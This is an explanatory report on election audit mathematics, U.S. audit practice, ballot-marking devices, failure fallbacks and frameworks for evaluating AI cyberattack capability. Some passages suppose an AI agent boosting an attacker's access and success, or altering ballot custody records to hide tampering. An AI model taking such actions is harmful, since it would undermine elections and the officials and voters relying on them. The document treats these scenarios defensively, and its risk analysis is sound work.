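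The risk limit is also not the chance that a result that has passed an audit is wrong. Suppose attackers falsified 900 results out of 1,000. Up to 45 of the false results (5 percent) might pass, along with the 100 true ones, so as many as 31 percent of the results that passed would be wrong. (Both sets of figures are invented.) Nobody can calculate either chance without knowing how often reported outcomes are wrong before any audit, and nobody knows that.

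A risk-limiting audit can change an election result only through a full hand count, so it can't replace a rightful winner if that count is accurate.

### The procedure

Officials first check that they have kept all the ballots secure since voting, a step called a compliance audit. They also need a ballot manifest, which lists every batch and the number of ballots in it. Lindeman and Stark give an example with 822 ballots in three batches of 230, 312 and 280. The manifest gives each ballot a number, so ballot 254 is the 24th in the second batch.

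They then commit to the results they will check, usually by publishing them, and choose the sample in public. People from different sides can roll dice to produce a seed, the starting number for a published formula that generates a list of ballot numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can run the formula and confirm the list. Lindeman and Stark advise against letting officials pick the ballots or using proprietary software such as Excel, because observers could not verify that every ballot had the same chance of selection.

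Drawing single ballots is much more efficient than drawing whole precincts. Lindeman and Stark say that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 random precincts.

Staff retrieve the selected ballots, and auditors read the votes on them. After each ballot or group of ballots, the auditors recalculate how strong the evidence is. They stop if it is strong enough and draw more ballots if it isn't, continuing to a full hand count if necessary. Officials may also switch to a full hand count at any point without weakening the guarantee. According to *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022), a full count becomes less work than continuing to sample once the sample reaches about 5 to 15 percent of the ballots.

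### Ballot polling: a worked example

In a ballot-polling audit, auditors sample ballots much as a pollster samples voters, and they need only the reported result from the voting system. The simplest and most widely tried method is BRAVO (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012).

Suppose candidate A reportedly beat candidate B by 55 percent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 percent. The auditors start with a score, T, of 1. They multiply T by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 each time they draw a ballot for A, and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 each time they draw one for B. They ignore ballots with no valid vote for either candidate. They stop when T reaches 1/0.05, or 20. At that point the sample is 20 times as likely under the reported result as under a tie. The quickest possible audit would take 32 ballots, all of them for A.

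Stark gives a short proof that this simple rule limits the risk. If the race was a tie, T is equally likely to rise or fall by a tenth at each draw, so its expected value stays the same: 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. T then behaves like the money of a gambler who enters a fair game with one dollar. Jean Ville published a theorem in 1939 showing that the chance of such a gambler ever having 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If A actually lost, the odds are against the gambler and the chance is smaller. For example, it is below 0.5 percent if the true result was 48 to 52.

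The theorem holds throughout the game, so auditors can check the score after every ballot without adding to the risk, which they could not do with an ordinary significance test.

If the reported result is right, T tends to grow, and its average rate of growth gives the expected sample size. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A ballot for A adds z_w = ln 1.1 = 0.09531, and a ballot for B adds z_l = ln 0.9 = −0.10536. Because 55 percent of the ballots are for A, the average gain per ballot is 0.55 × 0.09531 − 0.45 × 0.10536 = 0.005008. The auditors need a total gain of ln 20 = 2.996, and the last ballot usually carries them past it by about half of z_w. With p_w and p_l for the two candidates' shares of the vote, the formula is:

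expected sample = [ln(1/α) + z_w/2] / (p_w z_w + p_l z_l) = 3.0434 / 0.005008 ≈ 608 ballots

For a race of 51 to 49, the average gain falls to 0.00020 per ballot, and the expected sample rises to about 15,000. Stark's simulations averaged 598 and 14,930 ballots for the same two races, close to the formula's estimates. The gain per ballot is roughly proportional to the square of the margin, so a race with a margin one-fifth as large requires about 25 times as many ballots.

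These are averages, and individual audits vary widely. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for planning audits, about a quarter of polling audits need only 41 percent of the average number of ballots, but one in ten needs more than twice the average and one in a hundred more than four times the average. An office auditing the 55–45 race should therefore be ready to examine well over 1,200 ballots.

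In a large contest, the number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit needs to sample. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in 2008, and Barack Obama won the state with 61.1 percent of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a ballot-polling audit could have confirmed his win at a 10 percent risk limit with roughly 97 ballots. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, the median expected sample for BRAVO was 307 ballots. Small contests require auditors to check a much larger share of the ballots. If a town with 20,000 ballots has a 51–49 result, its officials might as well count them all.

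### Comparing ballots with their electronic records

Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if the voting system produces a cast-vote record for each ballot and they can find the matching paper ballot. They first check that the totals from the records show the reported winner, then compare randomly chosen records with the paper ballots. Stark likens this to checking an expense report, where an auditor confirms the addition and then compares some of the entries with the receipts.

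Suppose A's reported margin over B is 10 percent of all ballots. Recording a vote for B as a vote for A adds two votes to the margin, so if A did not really win, at least 5 percent of the records must be wrong. The chance that a random sample of n ballots includes none with a wrong record is at most 0.95^n, which falls below 5 percent at 59 ballots.

The rule that auditors use is slightly more cautious. It comes from Stark (2010), in *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*, and if every sampled record matches its ballot, it gives

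n = ln α / ln(1 − m/(2g))

where m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast and g is a safety factor, set here at 1.03905. The result is 61 ballots for a 10 percent margin and 310 for a 2 percent margin, after rounding up.

The Berkeley course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* explain why the factor is useful. With g equal to 1, a single record that credits the winner with the loser's vote would force a full hand count, even if a clerk had just pulled the wrong sheet from the box. With g a little above 1, the same mismatch only enlarges the sample, from 310 ballots to 650 for a 2 percent margin. A milder error, such as a scanner missing a faint mark for the loser, would add about 68 ballots.

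| Reported result | Ballot polling, average | Comparison, no mismatches | Comparison, one vote credited to the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 153 | 30 | 63 |
| 55–45 | 608 | 61 | 128 |
| 51–49 | About 15,000 | 310 | 650 |
| 50.5–49.5 | About 60,000 | 622 | 1,302 |

(The figures assume two candidates, no invalid votes and a 5 percent risk limit.)

Merced County, California, ran an audit of this kind after its November 2011 election. The closer of the two contests had a margin of about 2.7 percent of the 7,120 ballots. The county's voting system could not produce a record of how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of the ballots, and the software's totals gave the same winners. The four people present each supplied two digits of the seed used to select ballots at random. They drew 198 ballots, found no mismatches with the software's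 readings, and confirmed the outcomes of both contests at a 10 percent risk limit, as Lindeman and Stark report.

Many offices cannot match a record to its ballot, either because their equipment is old or because their precinct scanners drop ballots into a bin in no particular order to protect secrecy. They can instead count whole batches by hand and compare the totals, but this takes far more work. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, give estimates for a 1 percent margin in Connecticut. Auditors would have to read more than 500,000 ballots if they compared batches, and about 1,200 if they compared single ballots. (The second figure is about twice the one in the table, probably because it allows for some scanner errors.)

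### Other voting rules and wrong vote shares

Stark's 2020 paper extends these methods to many kinds of election by reducing them all to whether an average is more than ½. To check that A beat B, auditors give each ballot a number: 1 for a vote for A, 0 for a vote for B and ½ for anything else. A beat B if the average over all ballots is more than ½. With more candidates, auditors test every pair of a reported winner and a reported loser, and they stop only when all the tests succeed. If the reported outcome is wrong, at least one of the claims being tested is false, so running many tests does not increase the overall risk. The method also covers instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates, if auditors assign the numbers differently. Auditors tried it on an instant-runoff contest in San Francisco in November 2019.

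Stark's *ALPHA* addresses a weakness of BRAVO, which can require very large samples when the reported winner is correct but the reported shares are wrong. Suppose the report says 60–40 and the truth is 55–45. BRAVO then multiplies T by 1.2 or 0.8 for each ballot drawn. At the true shares, the logarithm of T drifts very slightly downward on average, so T may never reach 20. In Stark's simulations of this case, at least one BRAVO audit needed more than 10 million draws. ALPHA adjusts its multipliers to the ballots already drawn, and its average sample was 737 to 898 ballots, depending on how quickly it adjusted. When the reported shares were exactly right, ALPHA needed 2 to 37 percent more ballots than BRAVO in a 55–45 race and 26 to 65 percent more in a 51–49 race. The larger samples may still be worthwhile, since reported shares are rarely exact.

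### Why the attacker's skill is not in the formulas

The sample sizes depend on the margin, the risk limit and any mismatches that auditors find. The calculation doesn't include how an error arose or the skill of whoever caused it, because the proofs already allow for the reported result being wrong in any way.

In the comparison audit, an attacker who wants a false 10 percent margin has to leave at least 5 percent of the records in conflict with the paper. Better malware may be harder to find on the scanner, but it cannot reduce that percentage. Reporting a wider margin does not help either, because the auditors would draw fewer ballots but more of the records would have to be false. The auditors roll dice to choose the sample only after voters have marked the paper and officials have committed to the records, so the attacker cannot adapt to the choice.

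The risk limit, α, adds a factor to the rough estimate of risk used earlier for voting machines, a × s, where a is the chance of getting access and s is the chance that the attack then works. For a contest with a sound audit, the chance that a false winner stands is at most a × s × α. Even if an AI agent raised both a and s to 1, that chance would not exceed α. An attacker who falsified the winner in 20 such contests could expect at most one false result to survive, and each of the others would lead to a hand count that exposed the fraud.

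A skilled attacker could still make an election slower and more expensive. For example, they might corrupt many records, without changing the winner, to force a full hand count shortly before the certification deadline.

### Where skill can matter again

An audit cannot reveal that someone swapped, added or removed ballots before it began. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the paper is intact, the audit may be "mere theater". Hacking skill is of little use for changing paper, but it might help more in an office that keeps its only records of seals and storeroom access on a networked computer. An agent could alter those records to hide an accomplice's tampering.

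If staff copy the manifest's batch sizes from the voting system, malicious software could more easily keep ballots out of the sample by understating the size of a batch. Fuller and colleagues point out that errors in the batch sizes about as large as the margin are enough to void the guarantee. The usual remedy is to count the ballots in each batch by hand. Stark's method also covers missing ballots by treating each one in the way least favourable to the reported winner, so hiding ballots makes a false result harder to confirm. To use this method, officials need a reliable upper limit on the number of ballots cast.

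Ballot-marking devices give a skilled attacker the most direct way around an audit, because even a full hand count only adds up what a corrupted device printed. Rivest classed these devices as software-independent because he assumed that enough voters would check their printouts to notice a problem. Stark disagrees, citing experiments in which voters rarely did, and adds that officials cannot tell whether the device or the voter made a reported error. He concludes that an audit of these printouts cannot limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner. He is clearly right about the mathematics, because the proofs start from the paper and cannot account for votes it records wrongly, but how much protection voters provide is a practical question.

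The seed must also be unpredictable. An attacker who knew which ballots the auditors would draw could leave those records accurate and falsify others, and the real risk might then be close to 100 percent. Rolling dice in public after officials have committed to the results prevents this. Having several people contribute digits also helps, because one honest participant is enough to prevent the others from rigging the seed. Observers who run the formula on their own computers can detect tampering with the office's audit software.

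Publishing cast-vote records can expose how people voted, as Springer's work in Georgia showed. Some places, including Colorado, therefore withhold certain records. Stark shows that an audit can remain valid if auditors assume the worst case for any withheld records in the sample, but they may have to check more ballots.

Finally, the law has to let the full hand count replace the reported result. If officials may stop the audit early because of a deadline or a budget, an incorrect result can stand even if they drew the sample well.

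### Making audits cheaper

Some of the research on cost has tried to reduce the number of ballots sampled. BRAVO is designed to check the score after each ballot, but real auditors usually draw hundreds at a time. *ATHENA Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) offers a stopping rule for such rounds that needs about half as many ballots as BRAVO.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend audits to elections that earlier methods could not handle efficiently. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting mismatches between ballots and their records. Auditors work out the smallest number of wrong records that could have changed the outcome, then test whether the actual number is lower. This method is easier to explain than some others and works for more voting rules. But it usually needs larger samples than other methods that compare single ballots with their records, because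 it treats every mismatch as the worst kind, even an error that took a vote from the winner.

The method may be most useful for the single transferable vote, a system of ranked ballots that fills several seats at once. *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits of contests with three or more seats could quite often verify most of the winners and sometimes all of them. The chance of verifying all of them fell substantially as the number of seats rose. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) covers the Meek variant of the system. This work matters less for most American contests, in which the candidate with the most votes wins.

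For large American states, the biggest time saving may come from the manifest. Fuller and colleagues estimate that preparing it takes 95 to 99 percent of total audit time in these states at moderate margins, because someone has to handle every ballot. They propose estimating each batch's size, for example by weighing it, and checking the voting system's more exact figures against these estimates. Auditors then count a random selection of batches by hand. If all the counts match closely enough, the total error is very probably too small to matter, and the risk limit includes the remaining chance that it does matter.

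In their model of California with a 3 percent margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit 27 times faster. These speedups are calculated, not measured in a real audit. The saving is much smaller where staff already handle every ballot for another reason, such as opening mail envelopes.

Fuller and colleagues also describe a way to compare single ballots with their records when the paper is in random order. Auditors pick a ballot at random, read the identifier that the scanner printed on it, and look up the matching record. Normally they choose a record first and look for its ballot, which could mean searching a whole batch. The reversed method takes 55 percent fewer ballots than the leading polling methods for Connecticut with a 1 percent margin, and over 77 percent fewer for an average congressional district with a margin between 0.5 and 1 percent.

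Reversing the search gives an attacker a new way to hide false votes. A corrupted scanner could print the same identifier on several ballots, so that they all lead to one accurate record. Other records could then contain false votes under identifiers that appear on no ballot, and auditors would never look them up. The method therefore includes a test for repeated or blank identifiers in the sample. The sample for that test grows with the square root of the number of ballots cast, so the method's advantage over polling shrinks in larger electorates.

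## How paper records and audits perform in practice

A risk-limiting audit needs trustworthy paper ballots and a law that makes its hand count binding. Nearly all American elections now have paper ballots. Laws that require such an audit are less common, and experts disagree about whether machine-printed ballots are accurate enough to audit.

### Paper and audit coverage

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) projects that 96 percent of voters in 2026 will use a ballot with a paper record they can check. About 69 percent will mark the paper by hand and 27 percent will use a ballot-marking device. The report assigns the other 4 percent to paperless machines. That figure looks high because, according to Sherman (2026), a PolitiFact reporter, only Louisiana uses machines without a paper trail, and it has less than 2 percent of the country's registered voters. The 4 percent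 may include older touchscreen machines that do print a record, since the breakdown has no separate category for them.

Election audits vary widely by state. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that there is no national auditing standard. The MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* lists seven states that require risk-limiting audits and 36 that require traditional ones, in which officials check a fixed share of the machines, precincts or ballots. Nebraska is the only state whose statutes don't require an audit, but its officials still conduct one.

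Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* lists 16 states that conduct such audits. That probably includes states without a requirement, because the MIT Election Lab lists six states that have run pilots and three that let officials choose the method, in addition to the seven that require these audits. The Movement Advancement Project's *Post Election Audits Required* lists six states, rather than one, that require no audit of any kind. Some of these six may rely on an administrative rule instead of a statute, as several states reported doing in a federal survey corrected by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey* (2026).

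In most states, the audit is a useful check on the machines but does not limit the chance that a wrong winner stands. Auditing a fixed share of ballots can mean checking far more than a landslide requires and too few for a close race. States also differ in how they respond to a mismatch. In Massachusetts the secretary of state can order further audits, while Georgia's statutes prescribe no particular response, according to the MIT Election Lab. Georgia requires risk-limiting audits, yet even there officials may have discretion over whether a worrying sample leads to a binding hand count.

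### The federal demand for paper audits

In late August 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told states that his department would withhold security grants from any that did not agree to audit paper ballots after the election. *Homeland Security warns of Chinese parts in election machines* (Just the News, 2026) reports that the department wanted random audits because widely used voting machines contain Chinese-made components. In *Another election denial leader, hired by DHS, drafted letter threatening states* (2026), Cohen and Rivas quote a department spokesperson as saying that states had to take "critical, common-sense steps" before receiving their full grants, and report that 36 states already did what the department's letter to states required.

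According to a note by Vanderpool, a Substack writer, the grant terms would require governments to audit at least 5 percent of ballots by hand or lose 20 percent of the money. The terms would also require them to compare their voter rolls with a federal citizenship database.

Random paper audits are a sensible answer to doubts about foreign parts because they work no matter who made the machine. A flat 5 percent is a poor way to set the sample size, though. In a state with 10 million ballots, officials would have to read 500,000, even if a few hundred were enough to confirm a wide margin. In a town with 2,000 ballots, they would read only 100, which is too few for a close race.

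A federal judge, Amir Ali, blocked the conditions on September 28. *Trump can't force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Ali found that Congress had not authorised the conditions and that they did not relate to the purpose of the grants. *Judge strikes down Trump’s bid to cut states’ anti-terror funds* (Knutson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government had no "authority to extract unfunded reforms from states". He did not base the ruling on whether the audits were a good idea. The midterms took place five weeks later under the states' own audit laws.

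Under one of those laws, Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit on November 18. The legislature passed the law in 2021, and the state ran pilots for several years before the audits became mandatory for statewide elections held after August 31, 2026. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that the audited contests included the US Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. With a margin this wide, about 420 randomly drawn ballots would on average confirm the result at a 5 percent risk limit, so critics on the right were mistaken to call the audit worthless because it looked at only a fraction of the votes. One critic also wanted the state to publish its custody records for the ballots, which is a better point because no sample can make up for ballots that someone has swapped.

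### Colorado since 2017

Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017 and has held one after every statewide election since. In most counties, auditors compare individual ballots with their cast-vote records, and a mismatch may trigger a second round (Boulder County, 2025).

The audit process is fairly quick. In Colorado in 2025, counties finished counting on November 14, the state drew the random seed on November 17, and the counties had completed the audit by November 19 (Colorado Secretary of State, *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete*, 2025). That left a week for the canvass and then time for recounts before certification.

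The same statement says that the audits have never found a discrepancy caused by the voting system not working as intended. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* attributes that year's discrepancies to five causes, four of them human. Some judges misread a voter's intention during the count, some marks were ambiguous, and some auditors entered the wrong choice or pulled the wrong ballot. The fifth cause was a limitation of the voting system, which in rare cases counts a choice that the voter tried to withdraw without choosing anyone else. The statement does not cover these errors, because the software is working as intended when it makes them. State staff assign the causes after looking at images of the ballots, and they call their judgements "not definitive".

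Counties do more checking when an audit finds mismatches, as they should. Colorado's 2022 audit found none in the statewide races, but several counties, including Kiowa, Lincoln and Routt, found some in local races and had to do a second round, according to CPR News' *Colorado ballot counting machines tallied votes accurately* (2022). Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) reports that the November 2026 audit again found no discrepancies from voting-system errors.

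These results are good evidence that Colorado's scanners count accurately. They are weaker evidence about an attack, because the audits have only been tested on accidental errors. Clean audits also don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to alter the stored ballots or the list of batches.

### Georgia's hand counts

Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand instead of drawing a sample. The count took about a week and confirmed that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. It also found nearly 6,000 votes in four counties that were missing from the reported totals because staff had not scanned some ballots or had not uploaded a memory card. The missing votes narrowed Biden's lead, and a later machine recount put his final margin at 11,779 votes.

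Hand counters make mistakes as well. Reviewers later found that staff in Fulton County had entered some batches twice or mislabelled them during the hand count, although not on a scale that could have changed the winner. A hand count is an independent but inexact check on the machines, so small differences are normal. In the 2024 presidential audit, counties hand counted 442 batches, and 381 matched the machine totals exactly, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Officials said the other 61 were within the error they expected.

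Georgia now audits far more than the single contest every two years that Halderman and Springall criticised. Since July 2024, state law has required risk-limiting audits before certification and has covered more contests, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database*. In November 2026 the state audited a record 20 contests. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice on November 12 to start the selection.

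*Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (Focal News, 2026) describes the audit's results, which come from a report the state commissioned from the nonprofit VotingWorks. Auditors hand counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. They checked many ballots for more than one contest, making about 1.54 million checks in total, of which 99.98 percent matched. Officials attributed the roughly 300 mismatches to ordinary hand-counting error. The audit ended on November 18, and the secretary of state had certified the results by November 21, according to *It’s official* (Tagami, 2026).

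### Antrim County, Michigan

Antrim County is the best-known recent case of an American county publishing the wrong winner and using paper records to correct the result. Early on November 4, 2020, its unofficial totals showed Biden about 3,000 votes ahead, although the county is strongly Republican. Staff had changed some ballot designs in October but had not updated every scanner, so the election management system credited many votes to the wrong candidates when it combined the counts.

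The scanners had counted the presidential votes correctly, and their printed tapes had the right totals. The county corrected its figures within days. In December, officials counted the presidential ballots by hand and got 9,759 votes for Trump and 5,959 for Biden, a net difference of 12 votes from the certified result. Halderman, who examined the equipment for the state, traced the problem to human error and found no sign of an attack.

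Somebody noticed the Antrim error within hours because the result was so implausible. If the same mistake had moved 300 votes in an evenly divided county, it might have gone unnoticed until the canvass. The correction did not undo the political damage, as Trump's supporters cited the first totals for months as evidence of rigged machines, even though the hand count had already disproved this.

### Whether voters notice an altered printout

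For the 27 percent of voters who use a ballot-marking device, all of these checks depend on the voter noticing any error in the printout.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested whether voters notice errors on their printed ballots, using 241 participants in a mock polling place in Michigan. The researchers altered real voting machines to print one wrong choice on every ballot. Without prompting, 40 percent of participants looked over their printout, and only 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

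Suppose 100,000 people vote on such devices and the true margin is 1 percent, or 1,000 votes. An attacker needs to switch slightly more than 500 votes to change the outcome. If 6.6 percent of those voters complain, officials hear from about 33 people. They would also hear from people who had pressed the wrong name and blamed the machine. If one voter in 1,000 did that (an invented rate), there would be 100 such complaints, and officials could easily fail to recognize the 33 real ones.

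It was a mock election, so participants may have cared less about the result than real voters do. But observations in real elections are not much more encouraging. At a Tennessee polling place in 2018, researchers saw nearly half of voters put their printout in the scanner without looking at it, and those who did look spent about four seconds on average. Georgia's secretary of state commissioned a similar study in November 2020. Observers reported that about 80 percent of voters at least glanced at the ballot, but only 49 percent looked for a full second or more and 19 percent for more than five seconds, although a Georgia ballot can list a dozen or more contests.

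In the Michigan experiment, signs asking people to check their ballots made little difference. Spoken reminders from poll workers worked better, especially if participants also had a written list of the candidates they meant to choose. Well over half of the participants who had both reported the error.

In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots? Absolutely*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) required participants to compare the printout with a list. Participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests. Ballot length, ballot layout, the number of altered contests and their position on the page made almost no difference. People are evidently able to find the errors but usually don't try. Detection in a real election depends on how many voters would bring a list and use it, which a trial that requires everyone to check cannot measure.

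### The dispute over machine-printed ballots

*Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) argues that better checking would not be enough. A voter who spots a wrong name can ask for a new ballot, but that fixes only one vote. The voter can't prove what they pressed on the screen, so officials can't tell whether the device changed the vote or the voter is misremembering. If officials did conclude that devices had been changing votes, they would not know which other ballots were wrong, and the only remedy might be a new election. The paper recommends that most voters mark ballots by hand and that polling places keep the devices for people who need them, such as many voters with disabilities.

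Dan Wallach, a computer scientist, defended the devices in *On the Security of Ballot Marking Devices* (2019). He proposed that officials take machines out of service at random during voting and cast test votes on them, which would check the machines without relying on voters' memories. In *They May Look and Look, Yet Not See* (2022), Stark and Xie replied that malicious software could evade these tests by altering only a few votes and targeting voters whose behaviour a tester would be unlikely to imitate. Catching it reliably could take more tests than most polling places can run.

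Georgia's officials instead reply that people are less reliable than machines. In addition to its hand audits, the state now uses software to read the printed text in images of every ballot, according to Georgia Recorder (2026). The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) reports that this check covered 2,081,900 ballot cards and 1,785 contests in the May 2026 primary and found 159 discrepancies. After the June runoff, the Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) argued that mismatches with the voter's intention are most likely on hand-marked ballots.

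The image check is an improvement because it could reveal a device that changed only the barcode. It cannot replace a check of the paper itself, since a corrupted scanner could also alter the images. The argument about hand-marked ballots, however, conflates errors in reading a ballot with errors in printing one. Scanners read crisp printing more reliably than pen marks, and Colorado's reports of ambiguous marks are consistent with this. But the audit had no record of what voters pressed on the screen, so if a device had printed the wrong name in both the text and the barcode, the ballot would have counted as a match.

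How much this weakness matters depends on how many voters use the devices. If only 2 percent do, an attacker who switched all of their votes could overturn a margin of at most 4 percentage points, and switching that many would be conspicuous. In a state where nearly all in-person voters use them, altering a small, scattered share of the votes could be enough to change the outcome. Tuquero quotes Appel as saying that most states still rely on hand-marked ballots because of remaining weaknesses in voting machines.

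### Publishing cast-vote records

If officials publish every cast-vote record, anyone can add up the votes and confirm that the totals match the records. In a comparison audit, publishing the records before drawing the sample also shows the public that nobody changed them afterwards. But publication can reveal how someone voted if their ballot is unusual, for example if they were the only person in a precinct to vote by a certain method. Detailed records also make it easier for voters to prove how they voted, for instance by filling in minor contests in an agreed pattern, which would help people who buy votes or intimidate voters.

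*The Still Secret Ballot* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) found that releasing every ballot record from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, would have revealed a vote choice for at most 0.17 percent of voters. The precinct totals that the county already published could have revealed one for 0.05 percent. Most of the exposed voters had cast provisional ballots or ballots limited to federal contests, and an election office could protect them by merging small groups in the published data.

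Their estimate assumes that the records don't reveal the order in which people voted. Software can make this assumption false, as Springer's 2026 study of Georgia illustrates. Withholding some records, as Colorado does, reduces the danger but makes outside checking somewhat harder. A reasonable compromise is to publish most records after removing rare combinations, and to let auditors see the rest. Before publishing, the office would have to test whether the records still reveal the order.

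### When registration fails

A ballot audit cannot detect that an eligible voter left without voting. Election offices rely on other fallbacks for this problem, and these mostly work by making voters wait.

Officials may need days to check a provisional ballot, and they reject it if they cannot confirm that the voter was eligible. In June 2018, a printing error in Los Angeles County left about 118,000 names off the voter lists at some 1,500 polling places, and officials told affected voters to ask for provisional ballots. This protected voters who knew about the option and had time to wait. An attacker who deleted the same names would have caused much the same disruption.

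Poll workers can switch to paper pollbooks within minutes if the books are already at the polling place. Durham County, North Carolina, had trouble with its electronic pollbooks on Election Day in 2016 and switched to paper. Long lines formed, and the state extended voting at eight precincts by up to an hour. A later federal examination found no evidence of an attack. Paper pollbooks work less well where voters may use any polling place in the county, because staff with a printed list cannot see who has already voted elsewhere.

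Backups are slower but can repair the voter registration list itself. Restoring a database may take hours or longer, and staff have to re-enter any genuine changes made since the last good copy. They also have to know which copy is good, which is easier if they find the damage early. In principle, they can do that by checking change logs. But states removed over 21 million records in ordinary maintenance during the 2024 election cycle, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, so a few thousand malicious deletions would not stand out unless someone compared the logged deletions with the removals that staff had approved.

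The delay falls mostly on officials if they find the damage months before the election, but on voters if officials find it in the last week. Many offices also have few resources to spare for this work. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 percent of local election officials said their state or local government had not provided extra resources to make up for federal cuts.

### When results reporting fails

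When election-night totals are false or missing, the first fallbacks are fast. Officials can take a website offline within minutes and read totals from the scanners' tapes that night or the next morning. Antrim County took a few days to publish correct totals. The canvass is slower and catches smaller errors, such as a memory card that nobody uploaded. Georgia took up to 18 days after Election Day to certify results in 2026, and Colorado's counties had 22 days to finish the canvass.

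Candidates and the public bear this delay. It is harmless if everyone expects it, but rumours have two or three weeks to spread, and certification may not persuade people who have already accepted the first numbers. The paper ballots remain available long after this delay, since federal law requires officials to keep them for 22 months, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Cohen and Rivas report that Lycoming County, Pennsylvania, eventually hand counted more than 59,000 ballots from 2020 because activists demanded it, and found no significant differences from the machine totals.

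### Ballots returned electronically

Votes that military and overseas voters return electronically have no reliable paper record, because the voters never see the copies that officials print. If someone altered a ballot in transit, officials would print the altered version, and a risk-limiting audit would not detect the change.

In 2010 Washington, D.C., invited outsiders to attack a trial version of an internet voting system. A University of Michigan team took almost complete control of it within 48 hours and changed every vote in the mock election. Officials took nearly two business days to notice. In 2020 four federal agencies, including CISA and the FBI, warned states that returning ballots electronically is high risk even with safeguards. Estonia accepts that risk and offers internet voting to its whole electorate. About half of the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast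 online, and voters can use a phone to check that the server received their choice. Voters who check can detect some kinds of tampering, but internet votes leave no paper ballots for officials to count if a check reveals a problem.

The rough risk estimate used earlier has no factor α for these ballots, so the chance of a successful attack stays at a × s, and a more skilled AI agent raises it directly. Few people vote this way in American elections, so tampering could decide only a close contest. The fallback is to mail a paper ballot. Federal law requires offices to send overseas ballots 45 days before a federal election, so a voter who learns of a problem early may have time to do this, but someone on a ship who learns of it in the last week probably doesn't.

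| Failure | Fallback | How soon it works | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered registration record | Provisional ballot | The voter votes at once, officials decide days later | The voter |
| Electronic pollbook outage | Printed pollbook | Minutes, if it is on site | Voters in line |
| Corrupted registration database | Backup and change logs | Hours or longer after someone notices | Staff, or voters if the election is close |
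| False election-night totals | Results tapes, then the canvass | Hours to about three weeks | Candidates and the public |
| Wrong count of paper ballots | Audit, then a full hand count | Three days for Colorado's 2025 audit, about a week for Georgia's 2020 count | Officials and candidates |
| Altered printout from a ballot-marking device | A new ballot, if the voter notices | Minutes | The voter |
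| Altered electronic ballot | A mailed paper ballot | Days to weeks, and none after the deadline | Military and overseas voters |

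## Which capability tests bear on which part of an election system

Estimating risk from a cyber test score requires assumptions about who will use the model, what they will attack and what could stop them. AI developers have published methods for making these estimates for cyberattacks in general. Applying the methods to elections also requires asking what officials can still repair after an attack succeeds.

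### From a score to an estimate of risk

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes one of the more detailed methods. It argues that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make the expensive parts of a cyberattack cheap. Evaluators could track this danger by following the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a basket of typical goods.

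The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with a large set of other incidents, and chose seven kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI: phishing, malicious software, floods of traffic that overwhelm a website, interception of messages, attacks through previously unknown flaws, and two kinds of attack on web applications. Their framework divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to reaching the final goal.

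The next step is to find bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, effort or expertise. The evidence for these came from records of past breaches and from experts, who estimated how demanding each stage was relative to the others in historical cases. Evaluators test the model on the skills a bottleneck requires. They measure how much time the model saves, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

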